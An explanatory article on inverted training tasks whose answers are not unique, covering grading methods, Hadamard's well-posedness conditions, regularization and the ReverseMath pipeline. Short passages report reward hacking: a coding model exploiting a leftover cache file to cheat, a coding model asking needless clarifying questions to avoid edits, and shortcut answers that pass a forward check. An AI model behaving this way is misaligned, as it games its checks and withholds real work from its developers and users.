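# Inverted tasks with no unique answer in synthetic alignment training data

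## What an inverted task is and how it is rewarded

Developers train language models partly on tasks that programs or other models have written. One easy way to make such a task is to reverse an existing one, so that the old answer becomes part of the question and something the old question stated becomes the new answer. The original is the *forward task* and the new one is the *inverted task*. The developer already knows one answer to the inverted task, because the original question stated it. There may be other correct answers, though, and a scoring program that accepts only the known one would mark them wrong.

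Suppose 47 children are going on a school trip in buses that hold 12 each, and the task is to find how many buses the school needs. Dividing 47 by 12 gives a little under four, so the answer is 4. To invert this task, a developer hides the 12, provides the 4, and asks how many children each bus holds. The developer has recorded 12 as the answer, but the school would also need 4 buses if each held 13, 14 or 15. It would need five buses with 11 seats each, and only three with 16. Hiding the 47 instead allows even more answers, since any number of children from 37 to 48 would need 4 buses of 12. This happens because many different starting numbers round up to the same 4. If the original task had been to find the cost of 47 tickets at 12 euros each, the answer would be 564 euros, and 12 euros would be the only correct answer to the inverted task.

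The 12 that the developer hid and recorded is the *planted answer*. The *solution set* is all the answers that satisfy the question as written, here 12, 13, 14 and 15. The model that writes the inverted question is the *generator*, and the model that tries to answer it, in training or in a test, is the *solver*. A *grader*, which may be a program or another model, scores the solver's answers during training. It can use *exact-match grading*, which rewards only the planted 12 (in any notation, so "12.0" passes too). Or it can run a *forward check*, in which it puts the solver's 14 back into the original task, works out that 47 children in buses of 14 need 4 buses, and accepts the answer. Before the question reaches the solver, a *validity checker* decides whether it should enter the training data. A careful checker would try 13, see that it also works, and reject the question.

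Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a system of this kind in *REVERSEMATH*. Their program masks a randomly chosen number in a mathematics problem and adds the original answer as a known fact. A language model then rewrites the result as a natural question. They call the new answer "deterministic by construction", which is true of the label, since the hidden number is known, but the question may still have other answers. To check for this, they have a model attempt each new question and report if it finds more than one answer. They call this component a verifier, a word that other researchers use for the grader.

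### How a reward changes a model

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large collection of it. In *post-training*, developers then train the model to answer questions and follow instructions. Some of the data for this stage comes from people, and some is *synthetic*, meaning generated by programs or models. The model may learn by imitating worked answers (supervised fine-tuning) or by producing its own answers and receiving a score for each (reinforcement learning).

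For some years the score came from a second model that had learned human preferences. Training has since shifted to a fixed function that scores the answer directly, a change that *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) traces through DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and Tulu 3, an open training recipe. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. A unit test, an answer comparison and a theorem prover are among the examples of scoring functions in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026). *RESYN* (He, Weir and colleagues, 2026) describes one round of training. The developer's system draws a question, the model writes several candidate answers, and the grader gives each a 1 or a 0. An update to the model then makes the rewarded answers more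 likely and the others less likely.

A task can be verifiable in two ways. In most reasoning datasets, each question comes with a reference answer, and the grader looks for a match. He et al. find this limiting because many problems have several valid solutions, so they pair each question with a small program that tests the model's answer. Their example is Sudoku, where filling the grid is hard but checking it is easy. An inverted task can be graded either way. The bus question has an obvious forward check, but it also comes with a planted answer of 12, and comparing a response with that answer requires no further work.

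A common algorithm for RLVR is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Older methods trained a second network, often as large as the model itself, to estimate the expected reward on each question. GRPO instead samples a group of answers to the same question and uses their average score as the baseline. An answer has a positive advantage if it scores above the group's mean and a negative advantage if it scores below it (*OR Else*, 2026). Training reinforces answers with a positive advantage and suppresses those with a negative one. Zhao and colleagues used groups of eight. If a solver answers the bus question with 12 five times and 14 three times, exact-match grading scores the three 14s below average, and the update makes 14 less likely even though it is correct.

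Rewarding only exact matches can hurt training even when the tasks are not inverted. In the experiments with small search agents, this reward did worst of three designs in every repetition, even when the researchers measured success by exact matches. A reward that gives partial credit for overlapping words did best. Partial credit helps with both near misses and alternative correct answers, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the exact-match reward's worse performance came from the grader rejecting correct answers.

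### Why developers work backwards

Training with GRPO also requires a steady supply of new tasks. When all eight answers to a question are right, or all eight are wrong, none scores above the average and the model learns nothing from that question. As a model improves, it gets all eight answers right on more of its training questions. *MagicBeanStalk* (2026) describes scaling RLVR as increasingly a data problem for this reason, at a time when good human-written problems are running short. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, had the same problem when training its coding model. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports that the model began to get most training problems right, and that the company used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as for the previous version.

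Inversion suits this demand because the label exists before the problem is written. Writing new problems with reliable answers by hand is expensive, and having a model solve them first introduces that model's mistakes. It also limits difficulty, since problems the model cannot solve are dropped for lack of a label. *Auto-Formulating Dynamic Programming Problems with Large Language Models* (2025) gives two reasons to start from a correct solution and write a problem to fit it: the developer can trust the solution, and difficult problems stay in the data.

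For some problems the backward direction is also much easier. In *Deep Learning for Symbolic Mathematics*, Lample and Charton (2019) trained a network to integrate functions. Integration is hard even for software, and some functions, such as exp(x²), have no integral in terms of the usual functions. Differentiation always works and takes almost no time. So they generated random functions, differentiated them, and presented each derivative as a problem with the original function as its solution. They made 40 million training pairs this way, and another 20 million by integrating random functions with existing software. Even here, a derivative doesn't identify a single original function, because x² and x² + 5 have the same derivative, so mathematicians add an arbitrary constant to the answer.

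The task in *Global Lyapunov functions* (Alfarano, Charton and Hayat, 2024) is much more ambiguous. A Lyapunov function is a certificate that a system changing over time will stay near its resting point, and after more than a century mathematicians still have no general method for finding one. The researchers sampled Lyapunov functions first and then constructed systems to fit each one. Models trained on this data, with a few hundred easier examples mixed in, found Lyapunov functions for 10.1% of a set of random polynomial systems, against 2.1% for the best existing method. A stable system can have infinitely many Lyapunov functions. For one system in two variables, a·x² + b·y² works for every positive a and b. The sampled function could serve as an example to imitate in training, but the researchers could not grade a model's answer by comparing it with that function, so they used separate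 mathematical software to test each proposal.

Software is the largest source of inverted tasks. In *CLI-Gym*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) start with a program that passes all its tests and have an AI agent break the program's environment, for instance by corrupting a system library. The solver must then repair the damage. They produced 1,655 tasks with no human labour, using 2.3 billion tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write). The hand-built collection they compare it with has 229 tasks and took 93 contributors. In Cursor's similar "feature deletion" tasks, an agent removes a working feature from a codebase and the solver has to rebuild it. In both cases, the solver earns the reward if the tests pass, even if its solution differs from the original. *CUA-Gym* (2026) calls this family of methods, where developers alter or reverse-engineer something that works and then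 check the result with a program, the "dominant recipe" for producing RLVR data for digital agents.

Working backwards has limits. Laurent and Platzer (2022), in *Learning to Find Proofs and Theorems by Learning to Refine Search Strategies*, observe that synthetic generation works well for problems with a natural inverse, such as integration, but that for other problems, inventing a good one can be as hard as solving it. Alfarano and colleagues add that sampling solutions instead of problems skews the data, sometimes towards easier cases, and that the question may give away the answer. For example, if a polynomial is built from its roots and left in factored form, as in (X − 3)(X − 5), a model learns to read off the roots instead of calculating them.

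Zhao and colleagues found encouraging but modest evidence that inverted tasks improve a solver. They trained each of four small models in two ways on 1,000 school-level problems, once with a second copy of each problem and once with an inverted version instead. Across six benchmarks, the models trained with inverted problems scored best or tied for best in 14 of 24 comparisons, which also included the untrained models. Many of the margins were small. The researchers also chose which checkpoint to report for each benchmark by its score on that same benchmark, which tends to inflate the scores for both kinds of training.

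### The connection with alignment

Developers also use reinforcement learning for alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as their developers and users intend. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI constructed a dataset of realistic situations and studied whether the effects of rewarding beneficial conduct in them carry over to other settings. They also warn that reinforcement learning can introduce misalignment through *reward hacking*, in which a model collects the reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage.

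Inversion can supply data for several of these purposes. To teach a model to follow instructions, a developer can take a finished reply and have a generator write an instruction for it, although many instructions could have led to the same reply. To train a critic, a model that checks other models' work, the developer can insert a mistake into a correct solution and ask where it is. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Reverse Thinking*, make three kinds of backward question from the same source problems. One swaps the answer with a given condition, as in the bus example. Another gives an intermediate result and asks for the premises behind it. For the third, a model alters a correct solution so that it contains "at least one incorrect step". The altered solution could therefore contain a second error that nobody recorded, and a critic that found it would be right.

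Models also need to admit when a question has no definite answer, and ordinary RLVR seems to make them worse at this. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, found that standard training could cut the rate at which models decline unanswerable questions by more than 80%. They had a model alter solvable mathematics problems to make them unanswerable, for example by deleting a condition, and rewarded the reply "I don't know" to the altered problems. Replacing 10% of the training data with such problems raised one seven-billion-parameter model's refusal rate on unanswerable mathematics from 2% to 90%, but lowered its accuracy by a few points on several ordinary benchmarks. Two of the researchers checked a sample of the altered problems by hand and judged about 87% of them to be unanswerable.

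One example from Shi and colleagues shows how much depends on the grader. Someone writes consecutive positive integers on a blackboard, starting with 1, and erases one of them. The rest average 35 7/17, so the erased number is 7. Shi and colleagues delete the words about starting with 1, and now 7, 21, 37 and 40 all fit. A model with standard training assumed 18 numbers on the board and answered 37, as if it were the only answer. A model trained on the spoiled problems replied that it did not know, because infinitely many combinations would fit, though there are only four possible answers. Exact-match grading against the original 7 would fail both models, and a forward check would pass the one that answered 37. Shi and colleagues' grader checks for the phrase "I don't know", so it would not have penalized the second model for its faulty reasoning.

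Developers of commercial models have seen them learn unintended behaviour from slightly wrong rewards. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains that its models began to fill their metaphors with goblins and gremlins because a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality had favoured answers with creatures in them. The company applied that reward only in the Nerdy setting, yet the habit grew at nearly the same relative rate in answers outside it. In Cursor's feature-deletion tasks, the model cheated by finding a leftover cache file and using it to work out the signature of a function that the task had removed.

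Cursor also had a case relevant to questions with missing information. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) reports that the company's coding model learned to ask clarifying questions when an edit looked risky, because the reward did not penalize it for code it hadn't written. The developers wanted some clarifying questions, since asking is sensible when a request is ambiguous. But the reward did not discourage asking too often, so the model made fewer and fewer edits until the developers noticed and changed the reward.

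## Existence, uniqueness and stability

Scientists were reversing problems long before anyone trained a language model. In a CT scan, X-rays cross the body from many directions, and detectors measure how much of each beam comes out. Calculating those measurements from the density of the tissue is a *forward problem*. The scanner has to solve the *inverse problem* of calculating the density from the measurements. The names are partly a matter of convention, as Almasy explains in *Inverse Problems in Classical and Quantum Physics* (2009), but physicists normally call the direction from cause to effect forward. That direction tends to lose information, which anyone solving the inverse problem has to make up for, because several objects can produce the same measurements, just as 12, 13, 14 and 15 seats all lead to 4 buses.

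### Hadamard's three conditions

The French mathematician Jacques Hadamard worked out what a problem needs for a physicist to trust its solution. According to a biography published by the University of St Andrews, the idea of a "problem correctly posed" appears in an 1898 memoir. By Almasy's account, Hadamard's 1902 paper required only that a solution exist for any data and be unique. Later work, published in 1923, stressed that the solution should also depend continuously on the data, and Richard Courant was the first to state all three requirements together. Hadamard wanted the third because nobody knows physical data exactly, so if a tiny error in the data could change the solution completely, nobody would know the solution either.

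Bednarski and Roith (2025), in *Introduction to Regularization and Learning Methods for Inverse Problems*, call a problem *well-posed* if it meets these conditions:

1. Existence: the problem has a solution for every possible set of data.
2. Uniqueness: it has only one.
3. Stability: the solution changes continuously with the data.

A problem that fails any of these conditions is *ill-posed*. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics article *Ill-posed problems* defines continuity exactly. For every tolerance ε > 0, there must be a δ > 0 such that any two sets of data within δ of each other have solutions within ε of each other. This definition depends on how one measures distance between sets of data and between solutions.

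Hadamard's example of instability uses Laplace's equation, which describes steady temperatures. Suppose the temperature along one edge of a plate is a small ripple, (1/n)·cos(nx), and no heat crosses that edge. At a distance y from the edge, the temperature is (1/n)·cos(nx)·cosh(ny), and the last factor grows exponentially. With n = 10, a ripple of 0.1 degrees at the edge grows to about 1,100 degrees at distance 1. With n = 20, a ripple of 0.05 degrees grows to about 12 million. As n increases, the edge temperature approaches a constant zero, for which the solution is zero everywhere, but the temperature inside the plate grows without limit.

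Some real physical problems are ill-posed, such as working out the distribution of mass underground from gravity measurements. Hadamard had concluded that problems from physical reality are always well-posed, and for many years mathematicians treated ill-posed problems as anomalies. Kabanikhin (2008), in *Definitions and examples of inverse and ill-posed problems*, finds them in many branches of classical mathematics, including algebra.

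### The conditions restated for tasks

An inverted task has the same structure. Let F be the forward task, k the part of the original question that stays visible, u the hidden part and y the original answer. If U is the set of answers that the task allows, the solution set is

S(k, y) = {u in U : F(k, u) = y}.

In the bus question, F divides the number of children by the number of seats and rounds up. With k = 47, y = 4 and U the whole numbers, S is {12, 13, 14, 15}. If U included fractions, S would contain every number from 11.75 up to, but not including, 15⅔. A task writer who leaves U unstated relies on the solver to know that a bus has a whole number of seats.

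Existence here means that S is not empty, and uniqueness means that it has exactly one member. Stability means that a small change in y or k changes that member only slightly. Hadamard wanted a solution for all possible data, but a developer needs one only for the single k and y in each task. S can still be empty. For example, if the question states that 47 children need 9 buses, no whole number of seats per bus fits, because the children would need 8 buses with six seats each or 10 buses with five.

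### What "known by construction" secures

Zhao and colleagues describe the answer to an inverted problem as "known by construction". This description rests on a short proof. The developer starts with a hidden value, say 12, and records y = F(k, 12). Since 12 satisfies F(k, u) = y, it belongs to S, so S is not empty. The proof is sound if the recorded y is correct and the rewritten question still describes the same F and k.

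Either assumption can fail. Suppose a dataset wrongly gives the cost of 47 tickets at 12 euros each as 611 euros. The inverted question asks for the price of a ticket when 47 of them cost 611 euros. Its only solution is 13, but its label is the hidden number, 12, so exact-match grading would reward only a wrong answer. In Zhao and colleagues' system, a model's answer to each new question must match the hidden number, so this question would normally be rejected. They count such rejections as a loss of valid problems, but this one is correct because the label is false.

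Rewording a question can also leave it with no solution. In the original bus question, the school *needs* 4 buses. If a generator writes that the 47 children *fill* 4 buses, each bus must hold exactly 47/4 = 11.75 children, which is impossible.

The proof also doesn't show whether the answer is unique, since 13 may belong to S as well as 12. To establish uniqueness, the developer also needs to know that no other allowed value gives the same result under F. Multiplying by 47 guarantees this, but rounding up does not. Zhao and colleagues report that uniqueness can also fail because the program sometimes hides a number that the calculation doesn't use, such as a date. If the school trip is on 9 May, the number of buses doesn't depend on the 9, so when the program hides it, any day of the month is a correct answer.

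### Instability and the condition number

A task can have exactly one answer and still be fragile. Consider the equations

x + y = 2
x + 1.001y = 2.001.

Subtracting the first equation from the second leaves 0.001y = 0.001, so y = 1 and x = 1. Increasing 2.001 to 2.002, a change of 0.05%, gives y = 2 and x = 0, so each unknown changes by 100%.

The *condition number* κ measures this sensitivity as the largest factor by which a relative change in the data can grow on its way to the solution. For a linear system with matrix A, it equals ‖A‖·‖A⁻¹‖, the most that A can stretch a vector multiplied by the most that its inverse can. If the size of a vector is its largest entry, these two equations have κ = 2.001 × 2,001, or about 4,000. The change from 2.001 to 2.002 grew by a factor of about 2,000. Moving both right-hand sides by half as much in opposite directions, to 1.9995 and 2.0015, shifts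 the solution about as far, which gives the worst-case factor of about 4,000.

This system is well-posed by Hadamard's definition. Bednarski and Roith point out that linear maps between finite-dimensional spaces are always continuous, so a linear problem with finitely many unknowns and a unique solution can't fail the third condition. It can, however, come arbitrarily close to failing it. *Toward Well-Posed Problems in the Social Sciences* (2026), which applies Hadamard's conditions outside physics, treats a system with a very large κ as ill-posed in practice, even though it has a unique solution.

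Differentiation is a finite problem that can become less stable with more data. Suppose each reading of a car's position may be off by up to 1 centimetre. The speed calculated from two readings a second apart is then off by at most 2 centimetres per second, but if the readings are a hundredth of a second apart, the error can reach 2 metres per second. Bednarski and Roith show that, for N evenly spaced readings, differentiation can amplify errors by a factor of more than N − 1. Differentiation was the easy and reliable direction when Lample and Charton generated their integration problems because they had exact formulas, but it is the unstable direction with measured data.

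The condition number also matters for grading, because a forward check on decimal answers usually allows a small tolerance. If a solver answers (0, 2) to the original equations, substitution gives 2 and 2.002 instead of 2 and 2.001. A grader that accepts errors of up to 0.1% would pass this answer, although the correct one is (1, 1).

### How rounding creates extra answers

In written tasks, small errors in the data come mostly from rounding. For example, 1,000 euros earning compound interest at 3% a year grow to 1,344 euros in ten years. If the developer hides the rate and states this balance, the rate must lie between about 2.997% and 3.004%, so 3.00% is the only answer to two decimal places. But a generator may use more natural wording and say that the savings grew to "about 1,300 euros". To the nearest hundred, this covers balances from 1,250 to 1,350 euros, and any rate from about 2.26%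 to 3.05% fits. A solver that treats 1,300 as exact will answer 2.66%. Exact-match grading rejects this answer, while a forward check to the nearest hundred accepts it.

The rounding has become part of F, so many different rates now lead to the same stated balance. The condition number κ predicts how wide the range of those rates is. Near 3%, a 1% change in the balance corresponds to a change of about 3.4% in the rate, so κ is 3.4. The range of balances from 1,250 to 1,350 is about 7.4% of the true balance, and 3.4 times 7.4% is about 25%. A quarter of 3% is roughly 0.8 percentage points, which matches the range of rates from 2.26% to 3.05%. This range is wide because the rounding is coarse, even though κ is small.

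When κ is large, a rounding that looks harmless can leave a task without a unique answer. If a generator writes 2.001 as 2.00 in the second equation above, y can be anything from about −5 to 5. If it also writes 1.001 as 1.00, both equations become x + y = 2, which has infinitely many solutions. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics similarly describes badly conditioned systems as slightly altered versions of systems with no unique solution.

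### Faults that resemble non-uniqueness

A grader can mark a correct answer wrong even when the problem has only one solution, because the same solution can be written in different ways. The planted answer might be 1/2 and the solver's 0.5, or the planted answer might be (x + 1)² and the solver's x² + 2x + 1. The developer therefore needs a grader that recognises equal expressions. Such a grader would still not match x² with x² + 5, because they are different functions, even though both are correct answers when the task is to integrate 2x.

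The number of ways to reach an answer doesn't affect uniqueness either. One solver may subtract the equations above and another may substitute 2 − y for x, but both get (1, 1). A method belongs in the solution set only when the task is to produce one. For example, two different proofs are different answers when the task is to write a proof.

Vague wording is easier to mistake for non-uniqueness, as in this question: "Savings of 1,000 euros grew to exactly 1,300 euros in ten years. What was the yearly rate of interest?" The rate is 2.66% with compound interest and 3% with simple interest. The question has two readings with one answer each, while the bus question has one reading with four answers. Zhao and colleagues' checking model gives the same label to ambiguous problems and problems with several answers, which is enough for deciding what to discard. A developer who wants to keep a question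 needs to know which fault it has, because clearer wording would fix the interest question but not the bus question.

A task's difficulty is separate from whether it has a unique answer. Only one pair of prime numbers multiplies to 8,051, and finding it (83 and 97) by hand takes a while. With much larger primes, finding the pair can take vastly longer than multiplying it, but there is still only one pair. Finding two numbers that add up to 10 is easy, yet infinitely many pairs work. A checker that works by solving the task can confuse difficulty with the lack of a unique answer. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their model may reject a sound but hard problem because it fails to solve it.

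### How the classical theory restores an answer

Early attempts to solve inverse problems by computer produced many strange results. Almasy quotes S. Twomey, who recalled solutions that were "physically unacceptable but were mathematically acceptable". These solutions reproduced the measurements almost perfectly. The remedy was to add information that the measurements did not contain.

The simplest way to restore uniqueness is to allow fewer answers. If the bank in the savings question pays only whole percentages, 3% is the only possible rate between 2.26% and 3.05%. Restricting the answers can also restore stability. Tikhonov, Goncharsky and colleagues (1995) date this idea to 1943. It rests on a theorem by the Soviet mathematician Andrey Tikhonov, which is stated in Thermopedia, an engineering encyclopedia. Under this theorem, a forward map that is continuous and one-to-one on a *compact*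 set of candidates has a continuous inverse. When each candidate consists of finitely many numbers, a set is compact if it stays within fixed limits and includes its boundary. Because the theorem assumes a one-to-one map, it provides stability only where uniqueness already holds.

Hadamard's hot plate shows why limits help. If the plate cannot exceed 100 degrees up to distance 1, then a ripple of 0.1 degrees with n = 10 is impossible, because it would reach 1,100 degrees. Almasy credits C. Pucci with using such limits on Hadamard's problem in 1955.

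*Tikhonov regularization* handles cases where the data are noisy and nobody can name a suitable set in advance. It drops the demand that F(u) equal y exactly and looks for the u that minimizes

‖F(u) − y‖² + α‖u − μ‖².

The first term, the misfit, is small when u reproduces the data. The second is small when u is close to μ, a value that seems plausible beforehand. The number α sets the weight of the second term. If the size of the error in the data is known, the Encyclopedia of Mathematics recommends choosing α so that the misfit is about as large as that error, since a closer fit would only fit noise.

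For the same two equations, with μ = (0, 0) and α = 0.01, the method gives about (0.997, 0.998) when the right-hand side is 2.001. Changing 2.001 to 2.002 leaves this answer the same to three decimal places, whereas the exact solution jumps from (1, 1) to (0, 2). The method is more stable because the α term reduces the condition number of the matrix it inverts from about 16 million to about 400. But the answer no longer satisfies the equations exactly, since 0.997 + 0.998 is 1.995 instead of 2. If 2.002 was the true value, the correct answer was (0, 2), and the method's answer is far from it.

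The same idea works when the data are exact but allow more than one solution. Infinitely many pairs satisfy x + y = 2, and the one closest to (0, 0), called the *minimal-norm solution*, is (1, 1). A task writer can express a similar preference in words, such as by asking for the smallest answer, but this may not select the planted answer. The smallest possible bus has 12 seats, as planted, but the smallest group that needs four buses of 12 is 37 children, not the planted 47.

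In the Bayesian view, the solution to an inverse problem is a probability distribution. It combines a *prior* p(u), which states how likely each answer was before anyone saw the data, with a *likelihood* p(y | u), which states how likely the data would be if u were true. Bayes' rule gives the *posterior*:

p(u | y) = p(y | u)·p(u) / p(y).

Suppose that banks pay interest only in steps of a quarter of a percentage point and that all such rates are equally common. Then only 2.5%, 2.75% and 3% are consistent with savings of "about 1,300 euros", and each has a posterior probability of one third. This posterior fully answers the question, but a solver that has to name a single rate can match the planted one only a third of the time, however well it reasons. If the task instead asked for every rate that fits (the set-valued inverse), the solver could answer without knowing how common each rate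 is.

Tikhonov's method is a special case. Bednarski and Roith show that if the noise and the prior are both Gaussian, the most probable u is the one Tikhonov regularization selects, with α equal to the noise variance divided by the prior variance. Noisier data or a narrower prior therefore moves the answer closer to μ.

### Where the analogy weakens

A CT scan measures a particular patient, so if two arrangements of tissue fit the measurements equally well, at most one of them is the patient's. A prior about human anatomy can help to find it. In most inverted tasks, the solver has only the text, and there is no real object that makes one fitting answer right and another wrong. If a bus with 13 seats satisfies the text as well as one with 12, both answers are correct, and the planted answer only records how the developer made the question. Regularization can make the answer unique by adding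 a condition, but only if the solver can see that condition. If it exists only in the developer's records, the solver has to guess it.

Stability also loses some of its meaning. If all the givens are whole numbers, Hadamard's third condition holds automatically, because different sets of data are always at least 1 apart and a δ smaller than 1 leaves no other data to compare. We can still measure how far the answers move when a given changes by one step. If the number of buses rises from 4 to 5, the possible seats change from 12–15 to 10 or 11. For words there is no obvious step. Replacing "need" with "fill" changes one word of the bus question and removes every answer, while translating the whole question into French changes almost every word and leaves the answers the same.

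The theory also assumes that the forward map is known. Physicists know the law that connects tissue to X-ray measurements, and the rule for the buses is arithmetic. No such function connects an instruction to a reply, because the same instruction can lead to many good replies. A developer who asks a solver to infer the instruction behind a finished reply therefore can't check the answer by computing F(u) and comparing it with y. Someone has to judge whether the reply reasonably answers the proposed instruction, and careful people may disagree about which instructions belong in the solution set.

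## Mathematics problems with a hidden number

Researchers first hid numbers in mathematics problems to check a model's answers, and only later to make training data. In *Large Language Models are Better Reasoners with Self-Verification*, Weng, Zhu and colleagues (2022) had a model propose several answers to a question. They added each answer to the question as a fact, replaced one of the question's numbers with X, and asked the model to find X. They scored each answer by how often the model recovered the original number, and chose the answer with the highest score. On GSM8K, a widely used collection of school-level word problems, this raised one OpenAI model's accuracy from 60.8% to 65.1%. When they combined it with majority voting over many attempts, it added only 0.3 percentage points.

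One example from Weng and colleagues contains a number that cannot be recovered from the answer. Dana works 9 hours on Friday, 10 on Saturday and 3 on Sunday, at $13 an hour, and the problem is to find Dana's weekend pay. The answer is $169 however long Dana worked on Friday. They therefore hide every number in turn instead of choosing one at random. Any proposed answer scores few points when Friday's hours are hidden, so the other numbers determine the result.

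Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Forward-Backward Reasoning in Large Language Models for Mathematical Verification*, simplified the wording and combined both directions in a method called FOBAR. In their example, three consecutive odd numbers add up to 69, and the task is to find the smallest. Of 40 attempts, 24 gave the wrong answer, 23, and 16 gave the right one, 21. The researchers then hid the 69. Given 21, the model recovered 69 in all ten attempts, but given 23 it answered 75 every time, so FOBAR chose 21. Averaged over six benchmarks, the method beat majority voting by 1.8 points with an older model and by 0.3 with GPT-4. Jiang and colleagues note that a model probably can't recover a superfluous number, and that detecting such numbers is hard, but FOBAR also relies on the other numbers to settle the matter. (A later method, DuPO, uses the recovery of hidden information as a training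 reward.)

### From checking answers to asking questions

When a problem asks for a hidden number, a poor choice of which number to hide can leave it without a unique answer. In *Fill in the Blank*, Deb, Oza and colleagues (2023) turned three collections of word problems into tests of this kind. GPT-4 solved 92.8% of the original GSM8K problems but only 38.6% of the inverted ones. They counted an answer as correct only if it matched the hidden number, assuming that each blank had a unique answer.

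Deb and colleagues checked this assumption on 50 questions that their best method had failed, and found no blank that was impossible to determine. Failed questions are a good place to look, because a solver with several valid answers will often miss the planted one. Even so, finding none in 50 is compatible with a true rate of almost 6% among the failures. They describe the fault only as a blank that does not contribute to the answer. The seats in the bus question do contribute, so it is unclear whether Deb and colleagues would have counted a question like that.

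A sound original problem can still have an inversion with more than one answer. The bus question is sound as a forward task, but its inversion has four answers. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), which introduced GSM8K, reports that workers still disagreed about 1.7% of the problems in a final check, but that figure measures faults only in the forward tasks.

Deb and colleagues found the opposite fault in 10 of their 50 questions, where a solver could fill the blank without using the original answer. In one, Carla dresses three quarters of a set of octuplets in purple and the rest in blue, and the blank is the blue share, which must be a quarter. A solver that wrote "2", meaning two babies, would be stating the same fact in a different form.

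The researchers also tried hiding a whole phrase, which they expected to have several valid replacements, and graded the answers by hand with a forward check. In one problem, a football team played 22 games and won 15, and the hidden phrase stated that it won 8 more than it lost. The model filled the gap with "They won 15 games", which passes the forward check without any of the intended reasoning. With ordinary step-by-step prompting, 22 of 100 answers passed, and 14 of those used this kind of shortcut. Such answers can pass a forward check unless the task excludes them.

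Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *MetaMath*, turned inverted problems into training data on a large scale. Of their 395,000 examples, 55,000 use Weng and colleagues' wording and another 55,000 use FOBAR's. GPT-3.5 wrote the solutions, and the researchers kept only those that ended in the hidden number. This filter drops a question if the model never finds that number, but it keeps a question with several answers if the model guesses the number even once.

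Models trained to imitate the solutions in this data improved. A seven-billion-parameter model's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 60.6% to 64.4% when backward examples were added, but the training set also grew. A fairer comparison added 20,000 examples of one kind at a time to the same 80,000. More solutions to the old questions raised accuracy by 0.1 points and rephrased questions by 0.4, while the two kinds of backward question raised it by 2.3 and 2.6. These results are good evidence that inverted problems can teach a model something that repetition does not, even with an imperfect filter.

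In *Reverse Thinking Makes LLMs Stronger Reasoners* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a larger model writes a backward question for each original question, answers it, and checks whether the answer is consistent with the original. A smaller model then learns to answer the original question, write the backward one, and answer that too. On two mathematics benchmarks, this method, RevThink, beat the best alternative by 0.5 to 1.8 points in three of four comparisons and fell slightly behind in the fourth. Training only on answers to backward questions did much worse, and sometimes left the smaller model below its starting accuracy. In *Constructing Reverse Thinking*, Liu and colleagues train a model to choose between forward and backward reasoning. A separate classifier labels which direction suits each problem, and the solver earns a reward for starting its answer in that direction.

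### Which numbers are safe to hide

Whether an inverted problem has one answer depends on the steps between the hidden number and the result. Adding a known number or multiplying by a known nonzero number always gives different results for different inputs, so a solver can undo either step. In an example from Yu and colleagues, James buys 5 packs of beef weighing 4 pounds each, at $5.50 a pound, and pays $110. A developer can hide the 5, the 4 or the 5.50 and the problem will still have one answer, because dividing 110 by the other two numbers recovers the hidden one.

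Other operations give the same result for different inputs:

| Operation | Forward task and answer | Hidden number | Answers that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding up | 47 children in buses of 12 need 4 buses | 12 | 12, 13, 14, 15 |
| Remainder | 50 sweets, shared equally among 8 children, leave 2 over | 8 | 3, 4, 6, 8, 12, 16, 24, 48 |
| Absolute value | Temperatures of 5 and 12 degrees differ by 7 degrees | 12 | −2, 12 |
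| Maximum | The highest of the scores 14, 9 and 11 is 14 | 9 | Any score up to 14 |
| Number not used | Dana's weekend pay is $169 | 9 (Friday's hours) | Any possible number of hours |

The choice of number matters as much as the operation. If the developer hides the 50 sweets instead of the 8 children, infinitely many answers fit, such as 2, 10 and 18. Hiding the top score of 14 leaves only one answer, but the inverted question already states that the highest score was 14. In Dana's problem, any of the 10, the 3 and the 13 is safe to hide.

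When a step loses information about the hidden number, later steps that use only its result can't restore it. If each bus costs 150 euros, the bill for 47 children is 600 euros, but it would be the same for any number of children from 37 to 48. A second path from the hidden number to the result can restore the lost information. Suppose the school also buys every child a museum ticket for 5 euros. The total is now 835 euros, and only 47 children would produce it, because each additional child raises the bill.

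A problem can also have an extra answer when the hidden number is used twice in the calculation, even if no single step loses information. A rectangle with a perimeter of 20 metres and one side of 3 metres has an area of 3 × (10 − 3) = 21 square metres. If the developer hides the 3, 7 fits as well. A program that only searched for words such as "remainder" or "at least" would miss this case.

Another GSM8K problem, which Yu and colleagues print for a different purpose, has one number that is fairly safe to hide and one that isn't. Tonya is in a contest to eat hamburgers that weigh 4 ounces each, and last year's winner ate 84 ounces. She has to eat 22 hamburgers to beat that, since 21 would only equal it. If the developer hides the 84, then 85, 86 and 87 also fit the answer of 22. If the developer hides the 4, no other whole number fits, though 3.9 does. Deb and colleagues' program skips the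 first number in a problem and hides the second, which here is the 84.

Remainders may also help explain why Chen and colleagues found no significant gain from RevThink on number theory problems. They suggest that this subject is "less invertible". Number theory relies heavily on remainders, but the researchers did not test this explanation against others.

### How ReverseMath makes and checks a problem

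Zhao and colleagues' system, ReverseMath, has a model look for these faults before a problem enters the data. It works as follows:

1. A program hides one number at random, choosing among numerals and number words up to one hundred.
2. The program adds the original answer and a question asking for the hidden value.
3. A language model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, rewrites the result as a natural problem. Its instructions forbid new assumptions and changes to the other numbers.
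4. The same model receives the new problem in a separate request, without the hidden number. It reports LEAKAGE if the text gives the answer away and NO-UNIQUE-ANSWER if it finds several answers. Otherwise it returns its solution.
5. A program compares that solution with the hidden number and accepts the problem if they match.
6. If the problem fails at any point, the system discards it and tries again, up to a fixed limit.

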